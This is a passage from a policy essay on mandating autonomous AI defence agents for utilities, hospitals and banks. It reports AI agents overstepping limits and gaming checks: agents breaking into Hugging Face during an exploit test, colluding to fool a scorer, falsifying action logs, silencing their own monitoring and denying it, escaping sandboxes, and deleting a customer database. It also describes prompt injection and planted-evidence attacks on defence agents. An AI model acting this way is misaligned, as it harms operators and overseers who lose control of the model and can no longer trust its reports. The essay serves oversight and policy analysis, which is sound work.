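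Other lawmakers proposed different responses to the week's events. Cirrone (2026), in *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats*, reported that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to deploy more defensive AI tools and to regulate autonomous agents. Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors*, reported that Warner, who is due to chair the Intelligence Committee in the new Congress, wants a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities. More disclosure could make suppliers repair flaws sooner, but if it reveals more flaws, operators would also have more patches to install.

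### Did legal deadlines play a part?

BOD 26-04 is the American rule most likely to have caused a rush. This CISA directive gives federal civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. It doesn't cover national security systems, so it could not have set a deadline for the NSA's classified network. It doesn't bind banks, Apple or Microsoft either, although a contractor that runs government systems may have similar terms in its contract.

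The FAA is a civilian agency and must follow the directive, but its outage came from a router upgrade. The timing also doesn't fit, because the last of these outages was on 17 November and agencies probably had until 7 December to start meeting the new limits.

Fear of attack is enough to explain the haste, even without a rule requiring it. According to Stanciuc, banks and agencies felt pressure to close gaps quickly because they knew attackers had similar AI tools. Politicians had also encouraged speed. In April, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Sen. Mark Warner said in a statement that he hoped industry would "accelerate and reprioritize patching".

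The November outages are therefore not evidence that legal deadlines cause failures, but they do suggest how a deadline could add pressure to a system already under strain. An operator that hurries out of fear can still hold back a patch that fails its tests, but one facing a fixed date may have to install it anyway, switch off the affected system or break the rule.

A common deadline also makes operators install the same patch at about the same time. Suppose 1,000 operators need a patch that turns out to be faulty, and the fault is first reported after two days. If installations are spread evenly over 30 days, about 67 operators have the faulty patch by then. If everyone has to finish within three days, about 667 have it. Spreading out installations would help with the many faults that appear at once, but not with a defect like Microsoft's, which stayed hidden for more than three months.

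### Patch now or test first

Waiting to patch is also risky, but the risk depends heavily on the flaw. The security company VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. If that rate applied to Microsoft's October update, attackers would exploit about 20 of the 1,400 flaws it fixed. If each patch has a 0.1% chance of breaking something, as assumed earlier, rushing out only those 20 patches would have a 2% chance of doing so, and staff could test the rest properly.

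Nobody knows in advance exactly which 20 flaws attackers will choose. But an operator that rushed only the 140 patches for the most dangerous tenth of flaws would have a 13% chance of breaking something through haste, compared with 75% if it rushed every patch.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to test a patch before installing it. Installing it tonight without testing would carry a 1% chance of causing an outage, and testing it for a week first would reduce that chance to 0.1%. An outage would cost $200,000 and a breach $5 million. Skipping the test adds 0.9% of $200,000, or $1,800, to the expected cost of outages.

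The cost of waiting depends on whether attackers use the flaw. Suppose that if they do, they have a 1% chance of breaking into this hospital during the week of testing. If attackers are already using the flaw, the expected cost of waiting is 1% of the $5 million breach cost, or $50,000. For an ordinary flaw, the chance that attackers use it is 1.4%, so the expected cost is $700. The last row of the table shows a bank's payment system with the same breach cost but an outage cost of $10 million.

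| Patch | Cost of skipping the test | Cost of waiting a week | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw at the hospital | $1,800 | $700 | Test first |
| Flaw under attack at the hospital | $1,800 | $50,000 | Patch tonight |
| Flaw under attack in the payment system | $90,000 | $50,000 | Test first |

While the flaw remains open that week, the bank should reduce the risk, for example by blocking outside access to the vulnerable part, watching it more closely or paying for faster testing. But the example shows why a deadline that suits a hospital can be too short for a payment system with the same flaw.

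The 1.4% figure is based on past behaviour and may not last. If AI makes it easy to turn any patch into an attack, as the PaperCut attacker did within hours, attackers could exploit a much larger share of flaws. For the hospital, patching at once becomes cheaper even for ordinary flaws when that share passes 3.6%.

Repair deadlines can therefore reduce haste if they accurately separate dangerous flaws from low-risk ones. BOD 26-04 lets agencies postpone low-risk fixes while they repair the dangerous flaws, so it may leave more time for testing than an instruction to fix every flaw quickly. SEBI, India's securities regulator, asks firms to install the latest patches immediately, which doesn't help them decide which to install first.

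### Disruption now or a breach later

Some security specialists think the repairs are worth the outages. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit that promotes online safety, accepted in Forlini's article that staff don't always have time to test updates fully. But he compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. He expects the number of flaws and patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems in their software.

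The bridge comparison is fair when the alternative to an outage is a serious breach. A hospital is better off losing its email for a morning than having a criminal encrypt its patient records. But engineers choose when to close a bridge and warn drivers first, while passengers on 13 November had no warning. And if attackers use only about one in 70 flaws, most flaws are unlike a crack that will bring a bridge down.

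There is little sign of the peak yet. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, the number with no known patch tripled between May and November, so many patches are still to come. Tangermann reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, expects the race between attackers and defenders to continue as models improve.

Jeff Collins, who runs the IT company WanAware, told Forlini that AI now finds flaws at machine speed while testing and deployment safeguards are "stuck at human speed". If he is right, a defence agent that only installed patches faster would make outages more likely. An agent that also tested each patch on a realistic copy of the operator's systems would be more useful. However, Microsoft's experience shows that even careful tests miss faults when the copy differs from the real machines.

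## What an agent with privileged access can get wrong

A defence agent could interrupt the service it protects by installing a bad patch, cutting off a healthy machine, disabling the wrong account or following an attacker's instructions. Ordinary security software has some of these weaknesses too, but a defence agent can combine its actions in ways nobody planned, and it bases its choices partly on text that outsiders can write.

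### Two in the morning at a water utility

Suppose a water utility has two IT staff and no night shift. Its defence agent watches the office network and the control room computers, which staff use to start pumps and open valves. At two in the morning, an unfamiliar account logs in to a control room computer and starts changing settings. The account belongs to a contractor who is repairing a pump, but nobody recorded the job.

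The agent gathers inputs such as logs, recent emails and its supplier's reports on current attacks, and works out what probably happened. It then acts on other machines using its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it privileged access.

| Step | What the agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Reads logs, emails and threat reports | An attacker has planted instructions or false evidence in them |
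| Reasoning | Judges whether the login is an attack | It mistakes the contractor for an intruder |
| Credentials | Uses its keys to reach other machines | A thief has copied the keys or broken into the supplier |
| Actions | Isolates machines and disables accounts | It goes beyond what the utility allowed |

### Shutting off a healthy system

If an agent that could only give advice mistook a contractor repairing a pump for an intruder, someone would lose a few minutes in the morning. An agent that could act would isolate the control room computer, perhaps while the pump was only half repaired.

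Even an accurate agent could make this mistake often, because real attacks are rare. GPT-5 misjudged about 2% of alerts in the laboratory test described earlier. Suppose the utility's agent has that error rate for both real attacks and false alarms, and that five of the utility's 1,000 alerts a month are real. On average, the agent would correctly isolate 4.9 machines a month and wrongly isolate 19.9 (2% of 995), so about four out of five isolations would hit a healthy machine. For half of the isolations to be correct, the agent could misjudge only about 0.5% of the false alarms.

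A well-designed agent should do better than this, because it would look for more evidence before isolating a machine than before labelling an alert. But an operator can't work out from an accuracy figure alone how often the agent will disrupt operations. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with American and foreign partners, advises operators to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real events.

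An agent can also make a wrong decision worse by taking further actions based on it, warns Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written a paper on this problem, in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). At the utility, a backup computer might take over when the agent isolates the first one. The agent could then mistake the backup's commands to the pumps for a sign that the intruder has spread, and isolate the backup too.

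Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many routine faults. He worries about complicated faults that an agent can't fix and makes worse by trying. People would then have to understand the original problem and everything the agent had done since, possibly while it was still making changes. Hochstein gives no measurements, but Microsoft's email outage in November 2026 followed a similar pattern without an AI agent. An automatic move of Teams traffic helped to trigger that outage.

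### Planted text and false evidence

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is examining as one stream of text. Developers train models to ignore commands in the material, but the training doesn't always work. A defence agent has to read suspicious text anyway, because much of the evidence in an investigation is text the attacker wrote, such as emails and file names.

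An attacker could plant text to make the agent overlook a break-in. The attacker could also try to get the agent to isolate the computers that run a water utility's pumps, and so stop the water without taking over the pumps.

False evidence can have the same effect without containing any instructions. If an attacker makes a healthy computer look infected, the agent may isolate it while doing what the utility asked. Training a model to resist prompt injection does not prevent this. The agent would need to check the evidence against a source the attacker can't alter, such as a separate sensor or a phone call to the control room.

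Most measurements of prompt injection come from other kinds of agent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate agents built on 22 AI models. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded, but attackers could try repeatedly, and most of the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

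Developers have since made these attacks succeed much less often. In Anthropic's August 2025 tests of an agent that operates a web browser, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. In November, the company reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with further protections. The tests differed, so these figures give only an approximate measure of the improvement.

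A low attack success rate can also reflect a weak attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had reported success rates near zero.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor on every prompt injection test. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so a finished product should be harder to manipulate.

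Even a 1% success rate would be a problem if attackers could try easily and often. If each planted message had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 messages worked would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a message that fails once will often fail again.

Prompt injection has also affected products that organisations already use. In June 2025 Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker obtain a user's data by sending a single email, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. An attacker who exploited a similar flaw in a defence agent could also turn machines off.

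### When someone steals the agent's keys

An attacker who copies the agent's keys or breaks into its supplier can do whatever the agent can do. Most of this danger does not come from AI, as the break-in at the South Korean asset managers' IT provider showed.

A defence agent needs broader access than most security products because nobody can predict which machines an investigation will involve. An intruder who controls it can also give it instructions in plain language, without first learning how the network is arranged. Attackers did something similar in August 2025, when malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of programming tools, used AI assistants found on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys.

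Choosing a model is difficult for suppliers because security work often looks like an attack, and a model that refuses too many requests is of little use to a defender. Of the models that Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks most often, but it also refused malicious requests least often. An attacker who took over an agent built on such a model might get as much help from it as its owner does.

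### Agents that went beyond their task

An agent can also do harm when no attacker is involved and it has understood the situation correctly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

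OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw could not give an attacker a way in. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

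About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flags, which would have been enough to pass. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they began a large joint effort to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and their written reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

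The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the examples they saw were small trials. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. But a false log also misleads people who read it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking another company.

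Six days later, on 19 July, agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They used a recently disclosed Linux flaw to take over the machine running their test environment, and from there gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud. In a separate test that day, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

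The METR investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, covered only the period from 7 to 13 July, and had to rely heavily on AI to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that the researchers had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, a model that had played a small part in the attack.

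### Switching off the monitor

OpenAI's next disclosure, in October, concerned routine programming inside the company, which is closer to the daily work of a defence agent. On 3 October an agent repairing a testing system turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), someone had earlier told the agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat system, and the agent treated this as a reason to silence the alerts.

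Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a monitoring program while copying software from one project to another. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the program. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and reports several other cases in which agents launched software with its monitoring switched off.

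OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed too hard to finish their jobs, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The reason may not matter much to an operator. If the water utility's agent silenced an alarm system because its alerts interfered with a repair, the utility would miss the same alerts as if an intruder had silenced it.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a more encouraging trend in one of Anthropic's tests, which gave models a chance to leave a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop since Mythos 5 suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away.

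Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Anthropic now rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models as "very low" until the incidents of 2026 made it less certain.

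### What the incidents imply for a commercial product

All these results come from AI developers' own work and tests, so they don't show how often a defence agent on sale to utilities would misbehave. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the July runs as routine capability tests with certain safeguards disabled. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and Greenblatt attributes only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' job was also to break into software rather than protect it, as a defence agent would. Anthropic's 3.1% is a share of scenarios it designed to tempt the model, and real tasks should offer far fewer temptations.

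Anthropic, Meta and other companies disclosed similar incidents in the same summer, according to TechTarget. Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' working systems, one of which went unnoticed for months. In several of the incidents, a model used an accidental opening, such as an internet connection left on by mistake. A utility with old equipment and two IT staff probably has many such openings.

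Impossible tasks also occur outside laboratories. Suppose the utility tells its agent to install every urgent patch within three days and never to interrupt the water supply. If a patch requires restarting the only computer that controls the pumps, the agent can't obey both instructions. It might ask for help, but the July incident suggests it might instead look for a way around whatever blocks it. A legal deadline would make such conflicts more common.

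Commercial agents have already broken explicit limits in other kinds of work. In July 2025, a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. Replit apologised and separated its customers' test databases from their live ones. There seems to be no public report of a commercial defence agent exceeding its limits in this way, but few operators have given one full autonomy for long.

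### Pumps, valves and control rooms

If an agent isolates an office laptop by mistake, an employee may lose a morning's work, but isolating a computer that controls machinery can stop a physical process or leave it running with nobody able to see or adjust it. Such equipment is called operational technology (OT), and hospitals have it too. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) notes that CISA's guide is relevant to hospitals' energy, ventilation and life-safety systems.

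At the water utility, sensors in a tank measure the water level, and a small local computer starts the pump when the level falls. The control room computers collect readings from many sites and let staff change the settings. If the agent isolates a control room computer, the local computers may keep operating the pumps, but staff can no longer see the tank levels. If it cuts the link between a tank's sensor and a pump several kilometres away, the pump may stop, or keep running until the tank overflows.

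The time available to correct the mistake depends on the process. If the pumps stop at two in the morning and the tank holds eight hours of water, staff who arrive at eight have two hours to restart them. Electricity grids leave much less time, because supply and demand have to match from second to second.

Routine actions on an office network have stopped machinery. In 2008 an engineer installed a software update on an office computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in the US state of Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data in the control system. The safety system treated the missing data as a drop in the reactor's cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours. The safety system worked correctly, but the engineer hadn't known that the two computers shared data. A defence agent could easily miss the same connection when restarting the office computer.

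CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also want operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to do so. Where possible, operators should send data out of the control network for AI analysis, without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT.

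The guide is voluntary and dates from December 2025, so it predates the most capable current models. Better models may make fewer false judgements, but they will still need information about which pump depends on which sensor, and many utilities have no complete record of this. The guide does list "autonomous defense" as a possible use of AI on business networks, including to protect OT. Companies that sell AI security products, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the guide.

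A rule that required autonomous containment on every machine would therefore conflict with the advice of the American, British, Australian and other agencies that wrote the guide. But an agent kept out of the control network can't stop an intruder already inside it. The utility could let the agent act freely on office computers, where many attacks begin, and only raise an alarm about other machines.

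### People and scripts also make mistakes

People also cause outages. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast for five days after ransomware infected its business computers. Staff feared the attack would spread to the pipeline's controls, and shutting it down may have been the right decision given what they knew. An AI agent might have done the same, or it might have found within minutes that the controls were not infected.

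Routine work can go wrong too. In February 2017 an Amazon engineer mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended, which took many websites offline for about four hours. Software that follows fixed rules can also fail. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software misidentified an essential Windows file as a virus and disabled computers around the world, which led some hospitals in Rhode Island to postpone non-urgent operations.

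Direct comparisons between people and agents are rare. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals and several AI agents to look for flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. The best agent came second overall, and 82% of the flaws it reported were valid. The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals. This is good evidence that an agent can match skilled people at finding flaws on a real network, but the agents didn't have to decide which machines to shut off. No published study seems to have counted how often agents, analysts and playbooks wrongly isolate machines on the same network.

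Playbooks, human analysts and AI agents fail in different ways. A playbook that isolates the wrong machine will do so every time the same conditions occur, so staff can find the faulty rule and correct it. A tired analyst may miss an alert that a colleague would catch. An agent may respond differently to the same alert each time, because developers usually build some randomness into language models. This makes its mistakes harder to reproduce and correct.

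An attacker may also be able to buy a copy of the agent and test prompt injections on it until one works. People can be deceived too, for example by fraudulent emails, but an attacker can't practise repeatedly on the analyst who will be on duty during the attack.

In the earlier example of a water utility, the agent left the town as a whole $400,000 a year better off. If wrongly stopping the water supply costs the town $2 million, one extra stoppage every five years would cancel that gain. An agent that wrongly isolates 20 office laptops a month could still be worth having, provided that it almost never isolates the computers that run the pumps.

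## Who can supervise a compulsory agent

The case for requiring defence agents is that people are too slow to stop an attack. But regulators and security agencies also want people to oversee the agents. An agent loses much of its speed if someone checks every action carefully, and a hurried check may catch very little.

Suppliers face the same conflict. In July 2026 Microsoft launched Project Perception, a security system meant to find, assess and fix problems by itself. Montenegro (2026) writes in *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* that most of the system's value lies in acting autonomously, but that Microsoft still keeps a person in the loop when it acts.

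### Approval at machine speed

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations get more than 3,000 security alerts a day and that many never investigate nearly half of them. Suppose a hospital group gets 3,000 a day, or 125 an hour, and always has three analysts on duty. If an analyst must approve the agent's verdict on every alert, each analyst has an average of 1.4 minutes per verdict. It might take ten minutes to find out who logged in, what the machine does and whether someone had planned the work.

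The group could instead have the agent ask only when it wants to act, say on one alert in ten. Three analysts can handle that on an ordinary day, but an attack produces many requests at once. Suppose an intruder moves as fast as the one who took over an American high school's systems in seven minutes, and the agent asks to isolate 200 machines in those seven minutes.

| What needs approval | Requests | Time available for each | Analysts needed for ten-minute reviews |
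|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict | 125 an hour | 1.4 minutes | 21 |
| Actions on an ordinary day | 12.5 an hour | 14 minutes | 2 to 3 |
| Actions during a fast attack | 200 in seven minutes | 6 seconds | 286 |

Nobody can review a decision to isolate a hospital computer in six seconds. The analysts would have to approve or refuse everything, so approval becomes a formality just when mistakes do the most harm.

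The agent could combine the 200 requests into one plan, such as isolating every machine that a stolen account has used. The analysts could then spend two or three minutes on a single decision. People may also take plans more seriously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some users probably reject a plan because they want different software, so the gap doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous plan.

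Another way to save analysts' time is to let the AI close some alerts by itself. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulation of a very large company's network. A language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also dismissed 31 to 44% of the attacks. It did much better when fixed rules first decided which alerts it could close. The rules sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three fresh simulations, it dismissed four. These are best-case results, because the simulated company had complete logs from every system, which few real operators have.

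### When the AI says an email is safe

Having enough time doesn't guarantee a good review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. People may follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Bono's trial of Microsoft's email agent measured this among 167 professional analysts, who each sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdicts and a short explanation of each. (The other 59 got their emails in the agent's order but didn't know it.)

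The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by relabelling malicious emails as safe and adding an explanation that would have suited a harmless email of the same kind. Each analyst received one of these emails. Those who saw the false reassurance missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group.

This trial is probably the source of a claim in the Russian trade press that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as those working without it (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*). Bono's figures give a ratio of 2.7.

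The analysts did not accept all of the agent's verdicts. When it wrongly labelled a harmless email malicious, they made about as many mistakes as the control group. They also had good reason to trust its "safe" verdicts, because Bono had told them that 95% were correct. That trust helped them clear 86% of harmless emails, compared with 65% for the control group.

Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent has cleared, and Microsoft's product closes them without review. But analysts who were wrongly told that the planted attacks were safe still caught 54% of them, and without a review nobody would have caught any. They had to check about 20 "safe" emails for a roughly even chance of catching one mistake. That effort may not be worthwhile for ordinary email, but it could be for signs of an intruder in a hospital's network.

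Observations from a working SOC are consistent with this. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports that analysts and their AI assistant disagreed outright on seven cases. Each time, the assistant had judged the activity malicious and the analyst closed the case as benign, though only one of the seven was a clear error by the assistant. The paper concludes that the analysts stayed vigilant, but none of the seven cases shows an analyst overruling a verdict of "safe".

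### Approving dangerous commands

A larger experiment tested whether people notice when an agent asks to do something dangerous. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with its programming agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests.

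An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped only six of the 116 that it let through, so using both would have blocked 943. An operator that added a tired reviewer to a good automated check would gain very little.

The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer at a water utility would. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval as its default. But the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a defence agent would make many such changes.

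In one experiment, people who set rules for an AI agent in advance let through more overreach than people who had to approve every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something. They let through about 60%.

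The rules did so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote, then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. A security officer should know the systems better than these participants did, but a hospital that requires its agent to ask before using most of its powers also leaves those decisions to whoever is on duty.

### Better reviewers, human or automated

Some reviewers are better than others at rejecting wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task. On easy items where the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets followed it about 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Training may explain the gap, but so may the academy's selection of students, and the comparison can't separate the two.

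Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). This takes as long as working without the AI, so a SOC could do it only for a sample of cases or for its most serious decisions. According to the same review, explanations can increase over-reliance, although they help when checking the AI's output is much easier than doing the task alone. Bono's false reassurances came with plausible explanations.

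A second AI could check the first at machine speed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found that an agent reviewing its own work within the same conversation could introduce new errors. The researchers then built a system that had to state its conclusion before a separate process reviewed that conclusion and required stronger evidence to close an alert. The share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%. The researchers still recommend human review of high-impact decisions. AI models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a checking model may approve an error it would have made itself.

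### Who gives way: the Überlingen collision

Aviation already has a compulsory automatic defence that takes priority over a human supervisor. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft through their transponders, which radio their position and height. International rules require it on aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or are allowed to carry more than 19 passengers. When two aircraft are close to colliding, their systems coordinate by radio and order one crew to climb and the other to descend. On most aircraft, the pilots carry out the order by hand.

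On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was doing the work of two while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning equipment. Less than a minute before the collision, he noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, ordered the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren.

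The controller didn't know what TCAS had ordered, and the rules at the time weren't clear enough about which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization then changed the rules, so pilots must now follow a TCAS order even if a controller tells them the opposite, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an order, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the danger has passed.

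A defence agent could cause a similar conflict. If it isolates a control room computer that an engineer is trying to bring back into service, each may keep undoing the other's work. They need a rule for which one gives way, and each needs information about what the other is doing.

TCAS is a poor argument for giving defence agents final authority, though. It can only tell a crew to change or hold its vertical speed, usually for less than a minute. Aircraft use a common standard, and the other aircraft isn't trying to deceive it. Engineers could test it on huge numbers of simulated encounters, and they kept improving it after 2002 so that it could better reverse an order when the other crew did the opposite of what it was told.

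A defence agent has many more possible actions, works on networks that often lack complete records, and faces attackers who can plant false evidence. The comparison is closest for a narrow, reversible action, such as disconnecting an office laptop for an hour, and much weaker for an agent that can reconfigure a water utility's control network.

### A gap in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a "high-risk" AI system, override its output and stop it. Developers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. For infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

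According to recital 55 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, but systems such as those that monitor water pressure should. The developer of an AI pressure monitor would therefore have to design it for human oversight. The developer of a defence agent apparently would not, even if the agent could disconnect that monitor or stop a town's water pumps.

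Legislators probably wanted to avoid slowing down security software with extra paperwork. That was reasonable when most of it only raised alarms or blocked files, but an agent that can stop machinery may endanger people whatever its purpose.

The gap is likely but not certain, because recitals guide interpretation and can't override an article. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act, and its new definition of a safety component, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. A lawyer could argue that this covers an agent with access to the pumps. The word "solely" might also exclude from the gap an agent that manages routine equipment faults as well as attacks. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendment makes a component's intended purpose central, which favours the supplier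 of a product sold purely for security.

Even an agent that counted as high-risk would not face these duties yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026, the standards bodies published one standard for high-risk systems and were still working on the rest.

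### The RBI's clause 5.10

In KPMG's summary of a 2026 advisory from India's central bank, the RBI, clause 5.10 treats any AI tool or agent with access to systems as a "privileged non-human identity", whatever its purpose. Under the clause, banks should give it the least privilege it needs, limit where it can act, use approval gates, log everything it does and review its access periodically. The clause covers security agents as clearly as agents that handle loans.

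Banks already control their human administrators in much the same way. An administrator has a named account and a manager, and loses access to the payment system after moving to another job. Clause 5.10 lets the bank apply these controls to an agent without first deciding whether the agent is a safety component.

The limits on access are probably the strongest part, because they work even when nobody is on duty. An agent without permission to isolate the payment server can't do so, even if it assigns a high probability to an infection, unless it obtains other credentials. The approval gates depend on people like those in the experiments above. The summary sets no limit on how many requests one person may handle, so a bank could comply even if its analysts had only six seconds for each decision.

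Logs help people find out afterwards what went wrong. Clause 5.8 covers the agent's inputs, outputs, decisions and access to systems. Since agents at OpenAI have falsified records and silenced monitoring, a bank would need to keep the logs where its agent can't alter them.

These clauses are in an advisory for banks and payment companies, so they don't protect an Indian water utility. The EU's duties will be legally binding and apply to several kinds of infrastructure, but they may not cover the agent.

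### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a rule requires a water utility to install a defence agent, and the agent wrongly isolates the computers that run the pumps. The water supply stops, and a factory loses $2 million. The factory could blame the regulator that wrote the rule, the utility, the agent's supplier or the developer of the AI model inside it.

The regulator is the least likely to pay damages. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes decisions that involve policy discretion. A decision to require AI agents would almost certainly fall under that exclusion.

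The factory can most easily bring a claim against the utility, because it is the utility's customer. The utility could reply that the law made it install the agent. That defence is fairly good if the rule also fixed the agent's settings, but weak if the utility chose the product and decided to let it act on the pumps. A utility with two IT staff may have accepted the supplier's default settings without understanding them, but it would still be responsible for them.

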